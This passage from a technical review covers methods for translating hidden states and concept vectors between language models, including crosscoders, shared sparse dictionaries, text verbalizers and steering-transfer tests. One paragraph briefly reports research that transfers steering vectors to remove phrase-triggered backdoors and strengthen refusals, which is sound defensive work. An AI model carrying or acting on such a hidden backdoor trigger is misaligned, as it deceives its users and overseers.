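vec2vec and mini-vec2vec align one vector per text, from models trained to put similar texts close together. If a researcher instead put a generative model's hidden states for all tokens and layers into one collection, the clusters would probably reflect punctuation, position or common word fragments more than concepts. The very large states at the first token would distort the clusters further.

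Using one state per text at a fixed position, as in Lindsey's method, would make the collections more comparable. The researcher would still have to choose a layer in each model without pairs, and the radiology results show that the unpaired objective may not reveal a bad choice.

Aligning ready-made concept vectors would avoid the problem of tokens and positions, but there are usually too few of them. Suppose A and B each have vectors for the same 50 concepts, without labels. In the idealised model with r = 0.5, we can compare the true matching with one that swaps two concepts and leaves the other 48 correct. The true matching agrees better with the similarities by 1.7 standard deviations on average, so any given swap beats it about 5% of the time. With 1,225 possible swaps, about 57 would look better than the truth. The expected number falls to one at about 280 concepts, or about 3,200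 if r is 0.3. (This is plain arithmetic, not a published theorem, and it says only when the right matching would score best, not whether a program could find it.)

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no attempt to align the hidden states of two generative language models without pairs. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a similar method, optimal transport, to match layers of LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, but it ran both models on the same 2,552 prompts, so its data were paired. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) matches discovered concepts between versions of Llama-3.1-8B at different stages of training, which should be much easier than matching separate models. Even so, some of its highest-ranked matches at layer 15 were wrong, such as "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols".

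The most encouraging evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary generative model that Yin and colleagues included as a text encoder. Its vector for each text is the average of its hidden states over up to 128 tokens that it generates. These averages aligned with the vision encoders about as well as the two purpose-built sentence encoders did, with pooled errors of 0.008–0.019. Hidden states can therefore contain enough shared structure for unpaired alignment, at least after averaging. But the averaging removes much of the detail that a decoder for single concepts would need, and the alignment was with image models rather than another language model.

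Researchers who can run both models have plenty of paired examples, so alignment without pairs is useful mainly for stored vectors whose inputs are unknown.

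## Shared features, nonlinear maps and decoders that serve several models

Researchers who have far more paired states than a single matrix needs can train something more flexible, such as a dictionary of features that several models share, a nonlinear map, or a decoder that describes the states of several models in words. All of these need much more data than a few dozen anchors. Unlike a matrix, a decoder writes fluent text, so it can produce a plausible answer without reading it from the hidden state.

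### How a shared dictionary works

Chen and colleagues transferred a finished SAE from one model to another. A *crosscoder* instead learns one dictionary for two models from the start. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. Both models read the same text, and an encoder turns their two hidden states into one list of feature activations f₁, f₂, …, most of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds both states from that list,

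x̂ = Σ fⱼaⱼ + c_A and ŷ = Σ fⱼbⱼ + c_B,

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the directions of feature j in the two models, and c_A and c_B are constant offsets. The activations are the same for both models, but each model has its own directions. To translate a state from A to B, a researcher finds its active features and adds up B's directions for them.

A dictionary can handle some relations that no linear map can. Suppose two models represent three concepts like this:

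| Concept | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| "bread" | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| "river" | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| "joy" | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

A linear map that gets "bread" and "river" right must send "joy" to (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is at right angles to the correct answer. A sparse dictionary can explain the state with the single feature "joy" and output (0, 0, 1). This assumes that few features are active at once, because in A "joy" is identical to a mixture of "bread" and "river". Real dictionaries have many more features than the model has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap in this way.

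### Features that only look model-specific

Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find out what fine-tuning changes. If a feature's direction has near-zero length in the base model but substantial length in the chat model, the feature seems to represent a concept that only the chat model has. Minder and colleagues found that most of these "chat-only" features were artefacts of the training loss. Such artefacts could lead a researcher decoding across models to conclude wrongly that a concept has no counterpart in the other model.

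The standard crosscoder encourages sparsity by adding a penalty, λ Σ fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖), to the squared reconstruction error. This can cause *complete shrinkage*, in which a concept exists in both models but the penalty removes it from one. If fⱼ is 1 and the concept adds a component of length s to a model's state, the best length for the feature's direction in that model is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. For example, if λ is 0.4 and the concept has length 1 in the chat model, its direction there has length 0.8. If the concept has length 0.15 in the base model, its direction there has length zero, and its component is left in the reconstruction error.

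The second artefact, *latent decoupling*, occurs because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. A shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) when its activation is 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same activations incur a penalty of λ + λ. The crosscoder may therefore split a shared concept into two features that seem unrelated. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine of 1.

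To detect these artefacts, they take the chat model's direction for a feature and find the multiple of it that best explains the base model's states, given the feature's activations. They then divide this multiple by the corresponding one for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. The test detects shrinkage when applied to the base model's reconstruction error and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

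The better remedy is to remove the length penalty from the loss and use a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features in each batch. Short directions are then no longer pushed to zero, and representing one concept with two features uses up two of the limited places instead of one. The chat-only features in this version showed almost no sign of either artefact.

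The detection test relies on the base and chat models having nearly the same coordinates, because it uses a direction from one in the space of the other. For separately trained models, a researcher would have to estimate a new direction in the second model by regressing its states on the feature's activations.

### One dictionary for four model families

An ordinary crosscoder needs the states of both models to determine which features are active, so it can't decode a state from A unless B has processed the same text. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) designed a dictionary without this restriction. They trained it on the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from four families, each with its own tokenizer.

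The training data were 3.9 million positions in English educational web pages. At each position, the researchers extended the models' token windows until all four covered the same text, and kept each model's state at the last token of its window. About 93% of the windows contained a single token in every model.

Every model has its own encoder and decoder, but the 32,768 features are common to all. For each position, training works as follows:

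1. Each encoder gives every feature a non-negative activation.
2. The system divides each model's list of activations by its length, adds the four lists together and selects the 128 largest features. Half the time, it lets one randomly chosen model select the features alone.
3. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's state from that model's activations for the selected features.
4. Each decoder also rebuilds its model's state from the activations of every other model, after adjusting their overall scale.

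The researchers tested the design by removing individual parts in an earlier run with less data. Without the division in step 2, Gemma had 93% of the influence on the selection because its states are much larger. When selection always used all the models together, later selection from Gemma alone explained only 16% of the variance in Gemma's states, compared with 73% in the full design. Without step 4, the dictionary still reconstructed each model's own states well, but the variance it explained across models fell from 60% to 4%.

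With features selected using one model alone, the final dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in that model's states, compared with 83.1% for four dedicated SAEs, one for each model. Across models, the dictionary explained 74.9%, compared with 64% and 66% for the earlier shared dictionaries USAE and SPARC.

### Is the dictionary better than a linear map?

Ognev and colleagues also compared ridge regression with a version of the dictionary trained for less time. On average, the ridge maps, fitted on 1.7 million positions, explained 61.0% of the variance across models, and the dictionary explained 72.6%. The dictionary explained more on all twelve ordered pairs of models, by 8.5 to 17.9 percentage points.

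More data would hardly help the linear maps. With at most 2,048 inputs and 1.7 million positions, the error due to noise is tiny, even if neighbouring positions provide much less information than independent ones would. So 61.0% is close to the best any linear map can do here. The dictionary's advantage must come from its nonlinearity or from information the linear maps did not have.

The dictionary used information that the linear maps did not have. The score for translation from Llama to Gemma, for example, uses the true length of Gemma's activation vector to set the scale. In the earlier run, replacing this with a fixed scale for each model lowered the variance explained across models from 60.2% to 54.5%. A similar drop here would remove about half of the dictionary's advantage. In the paper's reported results for reconstruction across models, all four models also select the features together,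 so Gemma's own activations help determine which 128 features the translation from Llama can use.

The paper's appendix reports a fairer test. The researchers selected features using only the source model, fixed the scale in advance, and replaced the target's state with the translated one. They then measured how much of the target's ability to predict the next token survived, with 0 meaning the state is replaced by its mean and 1 meaning it is left unchanged. Translated states scored 0.92–0.96, and states rebuilt from the target's own activations scored 0.95–0.97. This shows that the dictionary translates well without information from the target. However, the researchers did not run ridge regression on the same test, so it remains uncertain how much a shared dictionary improves on a linear map.

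### Do shared features mean the same thing?

For naming concepts, which features are active matters more than explained variance. When the 128 active features were selected separately for each of the four models, an average of 59 were common to all four, compared with about 3 expected by chance. A typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.79 between models. The correlation was 0.43 when separate SAEs were trained and each feature was matched with its best partner afterwards. For two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts, it was still only 0.77.

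Training produces some of this agreement directly. Without step 4, the correlation in the earlier run fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap between the texts that most strongly activated a feature in different models fell by half. So the agreement is not good evidence that separately trained models learn the same features on their own. But because it was measured on new text, it does show that both models contain the information needed for a common set of features.

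The same caution applies to features that seem to belong to one model. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features looked specific to a single model, but only 305 still did in a sample of 100,000. Further checks left just 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, that responded in only one model. That number probably understates the real differences, because training a dictionary to translate between models does little to encourage features for content that only one of them has. Such content would be part of the variance that the dictionary fails to explain.

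Labels are a weaker point. A language model wrote descriptions for 100 features, and an automatic evaluation scored how well each description identified its feature in each model. Only 10.6% of the combinations of feature and model reached the researchers' threshold for a clear label, though the dedicated SAEs did no better, at 4–10%. Labels that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 over all four, which suggests that good labels carry over. (This average seems to include the model in which the label was already clear, so the figure for the others must be somewhat lower.)

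Many of the labelled features also concern word forms, such as possessives or the word "should". To find more abstract features, the researchers used matched pairs of texts to search for 13 families of concepts. They kept only features that responded in all four models and were confirmed on other text. Six features met these criteria, including two for positive and negative evaluation. A shared dictionary can only name concepts it has features for, and this search suggests that useful features for abstract concepts may be scarce.

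### Attaching a new model to labelled features

Training a joint dictionary again for every new model would take a lot of compute. *Atlas-Alignment* avoids this by fitting a linear map from the new model's neurons to the features of an existing dictionary, the atlas. The atlas is a labelled SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features. To fit the map, the researchers ran both models on 500,000 passages. Of the five methods they compared, a Procrustes map worked best for both finding concepts and steering.

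To search for a concept, the researcher writes a query that sets the relevant atlas features to 1 and all others to 0. The map turns this query into a score for every neuron in the new model, and the researcher inspects the text that activates the highest-scoring ones. A query for chess found neurons in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that responded to chess moves or chess software. The results for dreams were less exact. The neuron found in one version responded to a passage about dreams, but those in the other two responded to a hallucination caused by tiredness and to someone falling asleep on a plane. Every query produces a highest-scoring neuron, so examples like these need a comparison with random queries.

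The method avoids matching tokens by keeping only the largest value of each neuron or feature over a passage. This makes sense for quantities that are active when positive, such as SAE features, but is harder to justify for ordinary hidden states, whose axes and signs are largely arbitrary. Suppose a passage has two tokens, with states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A. In model B, the same states are rotated by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The largest value of each entry is then (1, 1) in A and (0, 1) in B, but rotating (1, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 1). A Procrustes fit on these summaries would therefore not recover the true rotation.

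Ognev and colleagues tested a linear attachment of this kind on their own dictionary, using individual tokens instead of whole passages. They trained the dictionary on three models, then attached Gemma without changing the features. They used ridge regression to map Gemma's states into Qwen3's space, where Qwen3's encoder selected the features. They compared this with training a new encoder and decoder for Gemma, and with training only a new decoder.

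| Method | Variance explained, relative to Gemma's own SAE | Correlation with the other models' activations | Features on which all four models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 98% | 0.79 | 60 of 128 |
| Linear map into Qwen3's space | 69% | 0.72 | 58 of 128 |
| New decoder only | 80% | Not reported | Not reported |

The linear map loses almost a third of the explained variance but selects nearly the same features. One reason is that reconstruction requires two maps, one into Qwen3's space and one back, and both add error, while reading a concept requires only the first. A researcher who wants to know which labelled features are active may therefore lose little by using a linear map, although it performs poorly by the usual measure of an SAE. Training the new encoder and decoder took under an hour on one GPU but used millions of aligned positions.

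### Nonlinear maps

A neural network can also map states directly, without a dictionary. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) learned maps between models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and used them to transfer steering vectors, in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. The vectors predictably changed the target model's behaviour in two tasks: removing backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a phrase) and refusing harmful requests. A third task was to separate useful knowledge a model had learned from the backdoor tied to it.

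Oozeer and colleagues also mapped between base and fine-tuned versions of a model with autoencoders, networks that here pass one version's state through a hidden layer to produce the other's. They report that these maps can reliably switch behaviour between the two versions. But fine-tuning often leaves a model's coordinates almost unchanged, as the no-map baseline in the vec2vec experiments suggested. A nonlinear map between versions of one model therefore has to outperform both an affine map and no map at all to show that its nonlinearity helps.

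The comparisons already described give little reason to expect large gains from nonlinearity. Neither Zhou and colleagues' small neural network nor vec2vec's networks beat simpler linear maps. Sudakov and colleagues did report gains, but these came from a nonlinear correction and a shared matrix together.

When there are few anchor pairs, many different maps can fit them, and extra capacity makes this problem worse. Between two models of width 4,096, a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units has about 33.6 million weights, twice as many as a matrix. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the network can also imitate any linear map, so making the map nonlinear only adds to the ways of fitting the same 50 anchors.

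The mathematics of training shows what happens to the rest of the space. Let the hidden layer compute ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each step of gradient descent changes W₁ by a sum of terms cᵢxᵢᵀ, one for each anchor xᵢ. After any number of steps, W₁ is therefore its random starting value W₁⁰ plus a sum of such terms. If a direction u is at right angles to all the anchors, every xᵢᵀu is zero, and

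W₁u = W₁⁰u.

The network has learned nothing about how to process u. Minimum-norm regression ignores this part of a new state, but the network passes it through random weights, which adds noise to its output. Starting with small weights or penalizing large ones can reduce the noise but doesn't supply the missing information.

With millions of pairs, a nonlinear map F can learn real curvature in the relation between two models. But like Sudakov and colleagues' design, it has no single matrix for moving a concept vector d from one model to the other. A researcher would have to average the predicted change, F(x + d) − F(x), over many states x, even though that change might differ greatly between contexts.

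### A text decoder for several models

A *verbalizer* is a language model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. Most verbalizers read only the states of the model they were built from. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) connects one decoder to several source models through adapters, each trained for one layer of one source model.

In the main setup, the source is layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B and the decoder is Qwen3-4B. An adapter turns the 4,096-entry source state into 64 *soft tokens*, which are vectors that take the place of word embeddings in the decoder's input. The decoder then receives a question such as "What was this person's profession?" but not the text that Llama read.

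Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers freeze the decoder and train the adapter so that Qwen can reproduce the original text from the soft tokens. They use about 469,000 short texts, including Wikipedia introductions, news, scientific abstracts, film reviews and chatbot requests. In the second, they train the adapter together with a LoRA, a small set of additional weights for the decoder, on about 951,000 question–answer pairs that another Qwen model wrote.

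This method needs no paired hidden states. The adapter is trained on Llama's states and the text that produced them, without Qwen's states for the same text. The text connects the two models, and the decoder's ability to understand language replaces the labelled vectors that other methods need. However, the method needs hundreds of thousands of examples instead of a few dozen anchors.

The researchers tested 1,500 questions about new texts. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares meanings using another model's embeddings.

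| Decoder for Llama-3.1-8B's states | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-4B, with a LoRA trained on Qwen's own states | 0.257 | 0.346 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

Llama decodes its own states slightly better than Qwen3-4B decodes them. The difference in ROUGE-L is 0.012 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.022), and the interval for BERTScore reaches zero. Size may explain part of the difference, because the Llama decoder has twice as many parameters. For Gemma-3-4B's states, neither its own decoder nor Qwen3-4B showed a consistent advantage.

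The third row shows whether the decoder can serve a new source model without further changes. The researchers trained the LoRA on Qwen's own states, froze it, and trained only a new adapter for Llama, and the scores fell moderately. In the opposite direction, a LoRA trained on Llama's states worked slightly better for Qwen than one trained on Qwen's own, so the skill of answering questions about states seems to transfer between models.

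Using a small decoder also saves computation. For Gemma-3-12B, training the 4B Qwen decoder took 14.3 GPU-hours per epoch over both stages, versus 33.6 for Gemma's own decoder. The paper describes the drop in quality as a 0.059 increase in validation loss. That figure is hard to interpret because the loss is averaged per token and the two decoders have different tokenizers.

Larger adapters did not reliably help, even with this much data. Among the simplest adapters, one with 100 million parameters and 8 soft tokens had a validation loss of 1.683. Another with a billion parameters and 128 soft tokens did worse, at 1.741. All the soft tokens are functions of the same hidden state, so adding more of them can't add information.

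### How much the decoder guesses

The question "What type of video games does this person stream?" already implies that the text is about someone who streams video games, so a verbalizer can name a popular game without using the hidden state. A score for free-text decoding therefore means little until we know how well the verbalizer would do with a state that contains no information about the text.

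*Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes several such controls. The original decoder did poorly without soft tokens, particularly on questions about facts, and soft tokens from a random adapter did not help. The most informative controls use decoders that have already learned what good answers look like. One kept the trained LoRA but removed the soft tokens. It did much better than the original decoder on questions about topic, tone or sentiment, so scores on those questions reflect what the decoder learned in training as well as information in the state. It did much worse than the full system on facts and one-sentence summaries.

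Removing the soft tokens also gives the decoder an input unlike any it saw in training, which could itself lower the score. Another control avoids this problem by training the decoder on states paired with the wrong texts, so that it learns the format and the most common answers but nothing specific to the state. The full system outperformed every control on facts and summaries, which is good evidence that it uses information from the state.

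It reads mostly coarse information. With the original text available, two language models scored samples of 50 answers per task for topic and detail, each from 0 to 5. The answers came from the version in which Qwen3-4B reads its own states.

| Task | Topic score of at least 3 | Detail score of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 64–70% | 24–30% |
| Topic, tone or sentiment | 40–54% | 24–26% |
| One-sentence summaries | 8–16% | 4–6% |

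One text reported that Syria had moved some of its security forces in Lebanon. The decoder produced a description of *Lebanese* forces entering a refugee camp to stop an influx of Palestinians. Several of the words were right, but the event was invented. This failure occurred within a single model, so an imperfect map between two models can't be the cause.

The improvement from larger decoders is ambiguous for the same reason. Qwen3-14B scored higher than Qwen3-4B on identical Llama states, but it may extract more from the states or may predict the answers better from the questions alone. Training both sizes on mismatched states and texts would distinguish these explanations, because Qwen3-14B would keep the same advantage only if it came from better use of the questions.

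A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing. The decoder's BERTScore on facts was 0.14 when the second training stage left out factual questions and 0.36 when it included them. Both versions started from the same adapter, which was trained to reproduce whole texts. The version trained without factual questions may not have learned to retrieve facts, or it may have written long answers where the reference was a single word.

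None of these tests strictly holds out concepts, since the test texts come from the same 15 sources as the training questions. A stricter test would leave a whole subject, such as medicine or sport, out of both stages and compare the answers with those of a decoder trained on mismatched pairs.

### Borrowing a verbalizer through a linear map

An approach that needs fewer resources is to map a vector into the space of a model that already has a verbalizer, a language model that turns hidden states into descriptions. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, introduced in May 2026, are suitable for this. They pair a verbalizer with a reconstructor, a second language model that tries to recover the hidden state from its description.

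A small experiment posted on a forum connected Qwen2.5-7B to the verbalizer for Gemma-3-27B. It used a ridge map, fitted on the average states of 800 Wikipedia sentences, to move 45 directions from a Qwen SAE into Gemma's space. Gemma's verbalizer described the mapped directions, and Qwen's verbalizer described the originals.

The author then embedded the descriptions and compared them by cosine similarity. The two descriptions of the same feature scored on average 0.16 higher than descriptions of different features (95% interval 0.12 to 0.21). The difference rose to 0.21 when the author mixed each mapped direction with an average Gemma state. This fits the distinction between states and displacements, because the verbalizer learned to describe whole states and an SAE direction is only a displacement.

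Comparing against other features controls for the general style of the descriptions, so the result is unlikely to be pure guesswork. But the author chose 45 features from varied subjects such as war, music and cooking, so even a coarse map could tell them apart. The 800 sentences also cover at most 22% of the directions in Qwen's space. One feature for food preparation became a feature for preparing *mushrooms*, and nobody would have noticed the error without Qwen's own description. The experiment is best treated as a pilot because it covers one pair of models and doesn't include a map fitted on shuffled pairs.

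Researchers could use Qwen's reconstructor to check for such inventions. They could give it Gemma's description and measure how closely the result matches the original Qwen direction, then delete individual details from the description and measure again. If removing "mushrooms" brought the reconstruction closer to the original, the detail probably came from the map or the verbalizer.

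## Whether a mapped vector works inside the other model

Most of the tests described so far compare a mapped vector with the target model's own vectors. Researchers can also insert the mapped vector into the target model and observe how the model behaves. Maps that score well on the comparison tests sometimes fail this one completely, and some poorly matched vectors pass it. How much a failure matters depends on whether the researcher wants to read a concept or change the target's behaviour.

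### How a close match can fail

A mapped vector can be nearest to the vector for the right name and still fail when injected, because the target model's later layers respond far more to some directions than to others. Suppose the correct vector is (1, 0) and the mapped vector is (1, 0.3). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, so retrieval will probably succeed. But if the later layers multiply the second coordinate by 20 and leave the first unchanged, the injection produces one unit of the intended effect and six units of an unintended one. Least squares doesn't prevent this, because it penalises errors equally in every direction of the target's space.

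The mapped vector may also lack the concept even when its cosine similarity to the correct state is high. Suppose the correct state is (10, 1), where the first coordinate is common to all texts and the second holds the concept. A map that returns (10, 0) has lost the concept, yet its cosine similarity to the correct state is 0.995. Subtracting the mean state from both vectors would reveal the loss.

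The length of the inserted state also matters. Each block normalises its input, so a state that is much too short still gives the next block the right direction, but the block then adds its output to the hidden state at full size. If the inserted state has length 1 and the block's output has length 10, the output dominates the sum. Even closely related models can need different steering strengths. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, report that a direction for cognitive biases controls an instruction-tuned model but does not transfer cleanly to a sibling distilled for reasoning. They used a fixed scale, so strength may explain part of the failure.

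A vector can also be injected at the wrong position. In a pilot run for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Fernando Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the unusually large state at the first token of a prompt, which disrupted attention for the rest of the generated text. For the main experiment, he moved the injection to the last token of a longer prompt.

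Finally, a correct match may reflect the topic rather than the concept. Suppose a list of 20 questions consists of ten pairs, with each pair on a different topic. A map that always identifies the right topic but selects between its two questions at random scores 50%, ten times the chance rate.

### Half the questions found, one model pair affected

Cárdenas Piepereit tested retrieval and injection on the same model pairs. He trained small neural networks to map middle-layer states from one model to another, then checked whether the mapped state for a new question was closest, among 20 candidates, to the target model's own state for that question. Chance accuracy was 5%.

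In the injection test, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the target model only the prompt "Answer:". He replaced the model's state at the last token, after a middle layer, with the mapped state, and the model generated 25 tokens. He ran the generated text through the target model, averaged its hidden states, and checked which of the 20 questions had the nearest state. He used ten questions with three random seeds each, for 30 trials per pair. As a control, he injected the mapped state of a different question and counted how often the output still matched the original one.

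| Source and target | Retrieval (95% interval) | Match after injection | Match after injecting a different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% (25–65%) | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% (30–70%) | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% (25–65%) | 0% | 3.3% |

Retrieval was clearly above chance for all three pairs of decoder-only models. For a fourth pair, from Qwen2 to the encoder of FLAN-T5, it was exactly 5%. Injection had a significant effect only on Phi-3-mini. The paper concludes that alignment between hidden states does not reliably predict whether an injected state will work.

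That may be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The 23.3% is seven successes out of 30, with a 95% interval of 10% to 40%. The p-value, corrected for testing three pairs, is 0.047, and it would have been 0.094 with one fewer success. The test also treats the 30 trials as independent, although each question appears three times, so as few as three questions could account for all seven successes. For the pairs with Mistral-7B, zero successes in 30 trials are consistent with a true rate of about 10%. The retrieval scores of 45% and 50% differ by a single question, which is too little to show which pair had the better map.

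The measure may also miss successful transfers. A model that received "What is the square of 9?" perfectly and wrote "81" might still be scored as a failure, because the state for "81" need not resemble the state for the question. The most helpful addition would be a ceiling condition that injects Mistral's *own* state for each question. Cárdenas Piepereit compared only the right question and a wrong one. If the ceiling condition also gave 0%, the zeros would be due to the test and not to the map.

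The successful outputs suggest that much of what transferred was the topic. An injected question about the square of 9 led Phi-3-mini to write about the area of a triangle, and one about how many wheels a bicycle has led it to write about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit describes this as transferring the carrier of a representation without its meaning. Less philosophically, the mapped state may have specified "simple geometry" or "counting parts" and lost the rest. Retrieval from 20 varied questions wouldn't detect that loss.

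### Close alignment without better answers

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin report a sharper contrast between how closely translated states match the other model's states and how well they work inside it. They fitted a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M. The translated states had a mean cosine of 0.97 with the larger model's own states, and the map explained 88% of the variance in those states after all states were scaled to length 1. They then gave both models the same context and multi-step reasoning question, and inserted the smaller model's translated states into the larger one.

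| States used at layer 16 of Pythia-410M | Answers containing the right word or phrase |
|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8% |
| Its own, plus translated states at a strength of 0.01 | 9.3% |
| A blend of its own and translated states (weight 0.30) | 4.9% |
| Translated states, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Translated states, not rescaled | 0.3% |
| Translated states from other prompts | 0.5% |
| Zeros | 0.3% |

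Adding translated states changed accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 1.3. Replacing the model's own states with them destroyed nearly all of its performance. The translated states were much too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with 68.7 for the model's own, because the map had learned to predict vectors of length 1. Rescaling them helped very little, so most of the damage must have another cause.

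Even at a cosine of 0.97, a state of length 68.7 can have an error of about 17 at right angles to the correct direction, and the later layers may be sensitive to that error. The first token may also contribute to the problem. The researchers seem to have replaced the states of the whole prompt, including the first token's. If they rescaled every token to the same average length, the first token's state would still have been far too short. Repeating the test with the first token left unchanged would settle whether it contributed.

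We can conclude less from the failure to improve answers than from the failure of replacement. The larger model already had the full context as input, so the smaller one could help only by adding information that the larger one had not extracted. It seems to have had little such information to add. When Pythia-160M wrote a text about the context and Pythia-410M answered from that text, accuracy was 8.3%, about the same as without any help. The added vectors were also at most about 1% as long as the states they were added to, so we should expect almost no change whether the map is good or bad.

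Perhaps few of the counted answers were real answers in any condition. The researchers audited 65 outputs that contained the right string of letters, which is a looser rule than the one in the table. Only five answered the question, all from the condition in which the smaller model wrote text.

The numbers don't support Zhang and Xin's further claim that the right prompt's state carries a remaining signal. They argue this because states from other prompts did just as much damage as replacement. But rescaled states from the right prompt gave about three correct answers in 396, and states from other prompts gave about two in 383.

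This result may be compatible with that of Chen and colleagues, whose hybrid of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M still predicted text usably. The hybrid's loss was 0.85 higher than Pythia-160M's, so on average it gave the correct token less than half the probability that Pythia-160M did. An error of this size can do much less harm when predicting ordinary text than in a chain of reasoning. Together, the studies suggest that a linear map between middle layers can preserve enough for rough prediction while losing what a harder task needs.

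Zhang and Xin did not test whether one could identify a prompt from its translated state, so we can't infer anything about naming concepts from this experiment.

### When mapped vectors do steer

Adding one direction disturbs the model much less than replacing whole states, and it succeeds more often. Murphy and Brostow's rotated word vectors and several of the regression maps described earlier produced clear effects in the target model.

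Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, tested steering with translated directions across all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), translated directions had a win rate of 71.0% at the best positive strength for each pair. The rate was 68.0% for the target models' own directions, 67.3% for a universal direction and 65.7% for the baseline. The advantage of the translated directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and the comparison covers only five models.

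The 71% is weak evidence that translated directions work as well as native ones. The native directions were only 2.3 percentage points above the baseline, so the test could barely distinguish a good translation from a poor one. Picking the best strength for each pair after seeing the results also raises a win rate, even if steering has no effect, so the comparison is fair only if the native directions had the same choice of strengths. The difference in effect size, measured at a strength fixed in advance, would be more informative than a win rate.

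A mapped vector can steer the target model even when it is poorly aligned with that model's own vector. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) fitted maps between models that read both images and text. In one test, the researchers used maps fitted on images to transfer emotion vectors made from text. For the four ordered pairs involving Ministral-3, the mapped vectors had cosines of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the target's own. Steering with them still changed the probability of the intended emotion more than the probabilities of five others, and subtracting the vectors reversed the effect.

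The mapped vector points mostly in the wrong direction, but the incorrect component has little effect on the target model's later layers. This is the opposite of the failure described at the start.

### The best direction for reading is not the best for steering

Some of the gap between alignment and function exists within a single model. Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering along a family of directions,

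w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the mean states of texts with and without the concept, and Σ describes how much states vary within each group. For large λ, w is close to the mean difference. Smaller values reduce the weight of directions in which the states vary a lot, which makes w a better detector.

Suppose Δμ is (1, 1), and the states within each group have a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 3 in the second. The best detector gives the first coordinate nine times as much weight as the second because the second is noisier. But if the later layers respond mainly to the second coordinate, moving the states in the detector's direction will have little effect.

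The researchers tested 14 such directions for truthfulness and sentiment in their three models, at a fixed side effect. Probing worked best when λ was near the average variance within the groups, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference itself. For all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ equal to the average variance had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. The best directions for probing and steering still differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, and also when the texts for probing and steering had the same format.

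The table gives the layer sweep results for truthfulness in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which show how far the two can diverge. The steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the best false one.

| Layer (of 32) | AUROC of the best probe | Steering effect of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 14 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
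| 24 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 28 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

At layer 28, a probe still detects truthfulness almost as well as at any other layer, but injecting the model's own truthfulness vector there barely changes its answers. Even a perfect map into that layer would therefore fail an injection test. The steering effect for sentiment, however, stayed strong in LLaMA's upper layers.

In Gemma-3-12B, by contrast, the mean difference is a poor detector, with an AUROC of about 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but steering with it works.

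### Carrying both kinds of direction between models

Sadeghi and Becker then mapped the directions between all six ordered pairs of their models, using the separate rules for probes and displacements. They added a third concept, "unknown", which separates questions a model never answered correctly in six attempts from the rest. For "unknown", they measured steering by how often it turned uncertain wrong answers into "I don't know".

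| Concept | Above-chance AUROC kept by the mapped probe | Steering effect kept by the mapped mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| "Unknown" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

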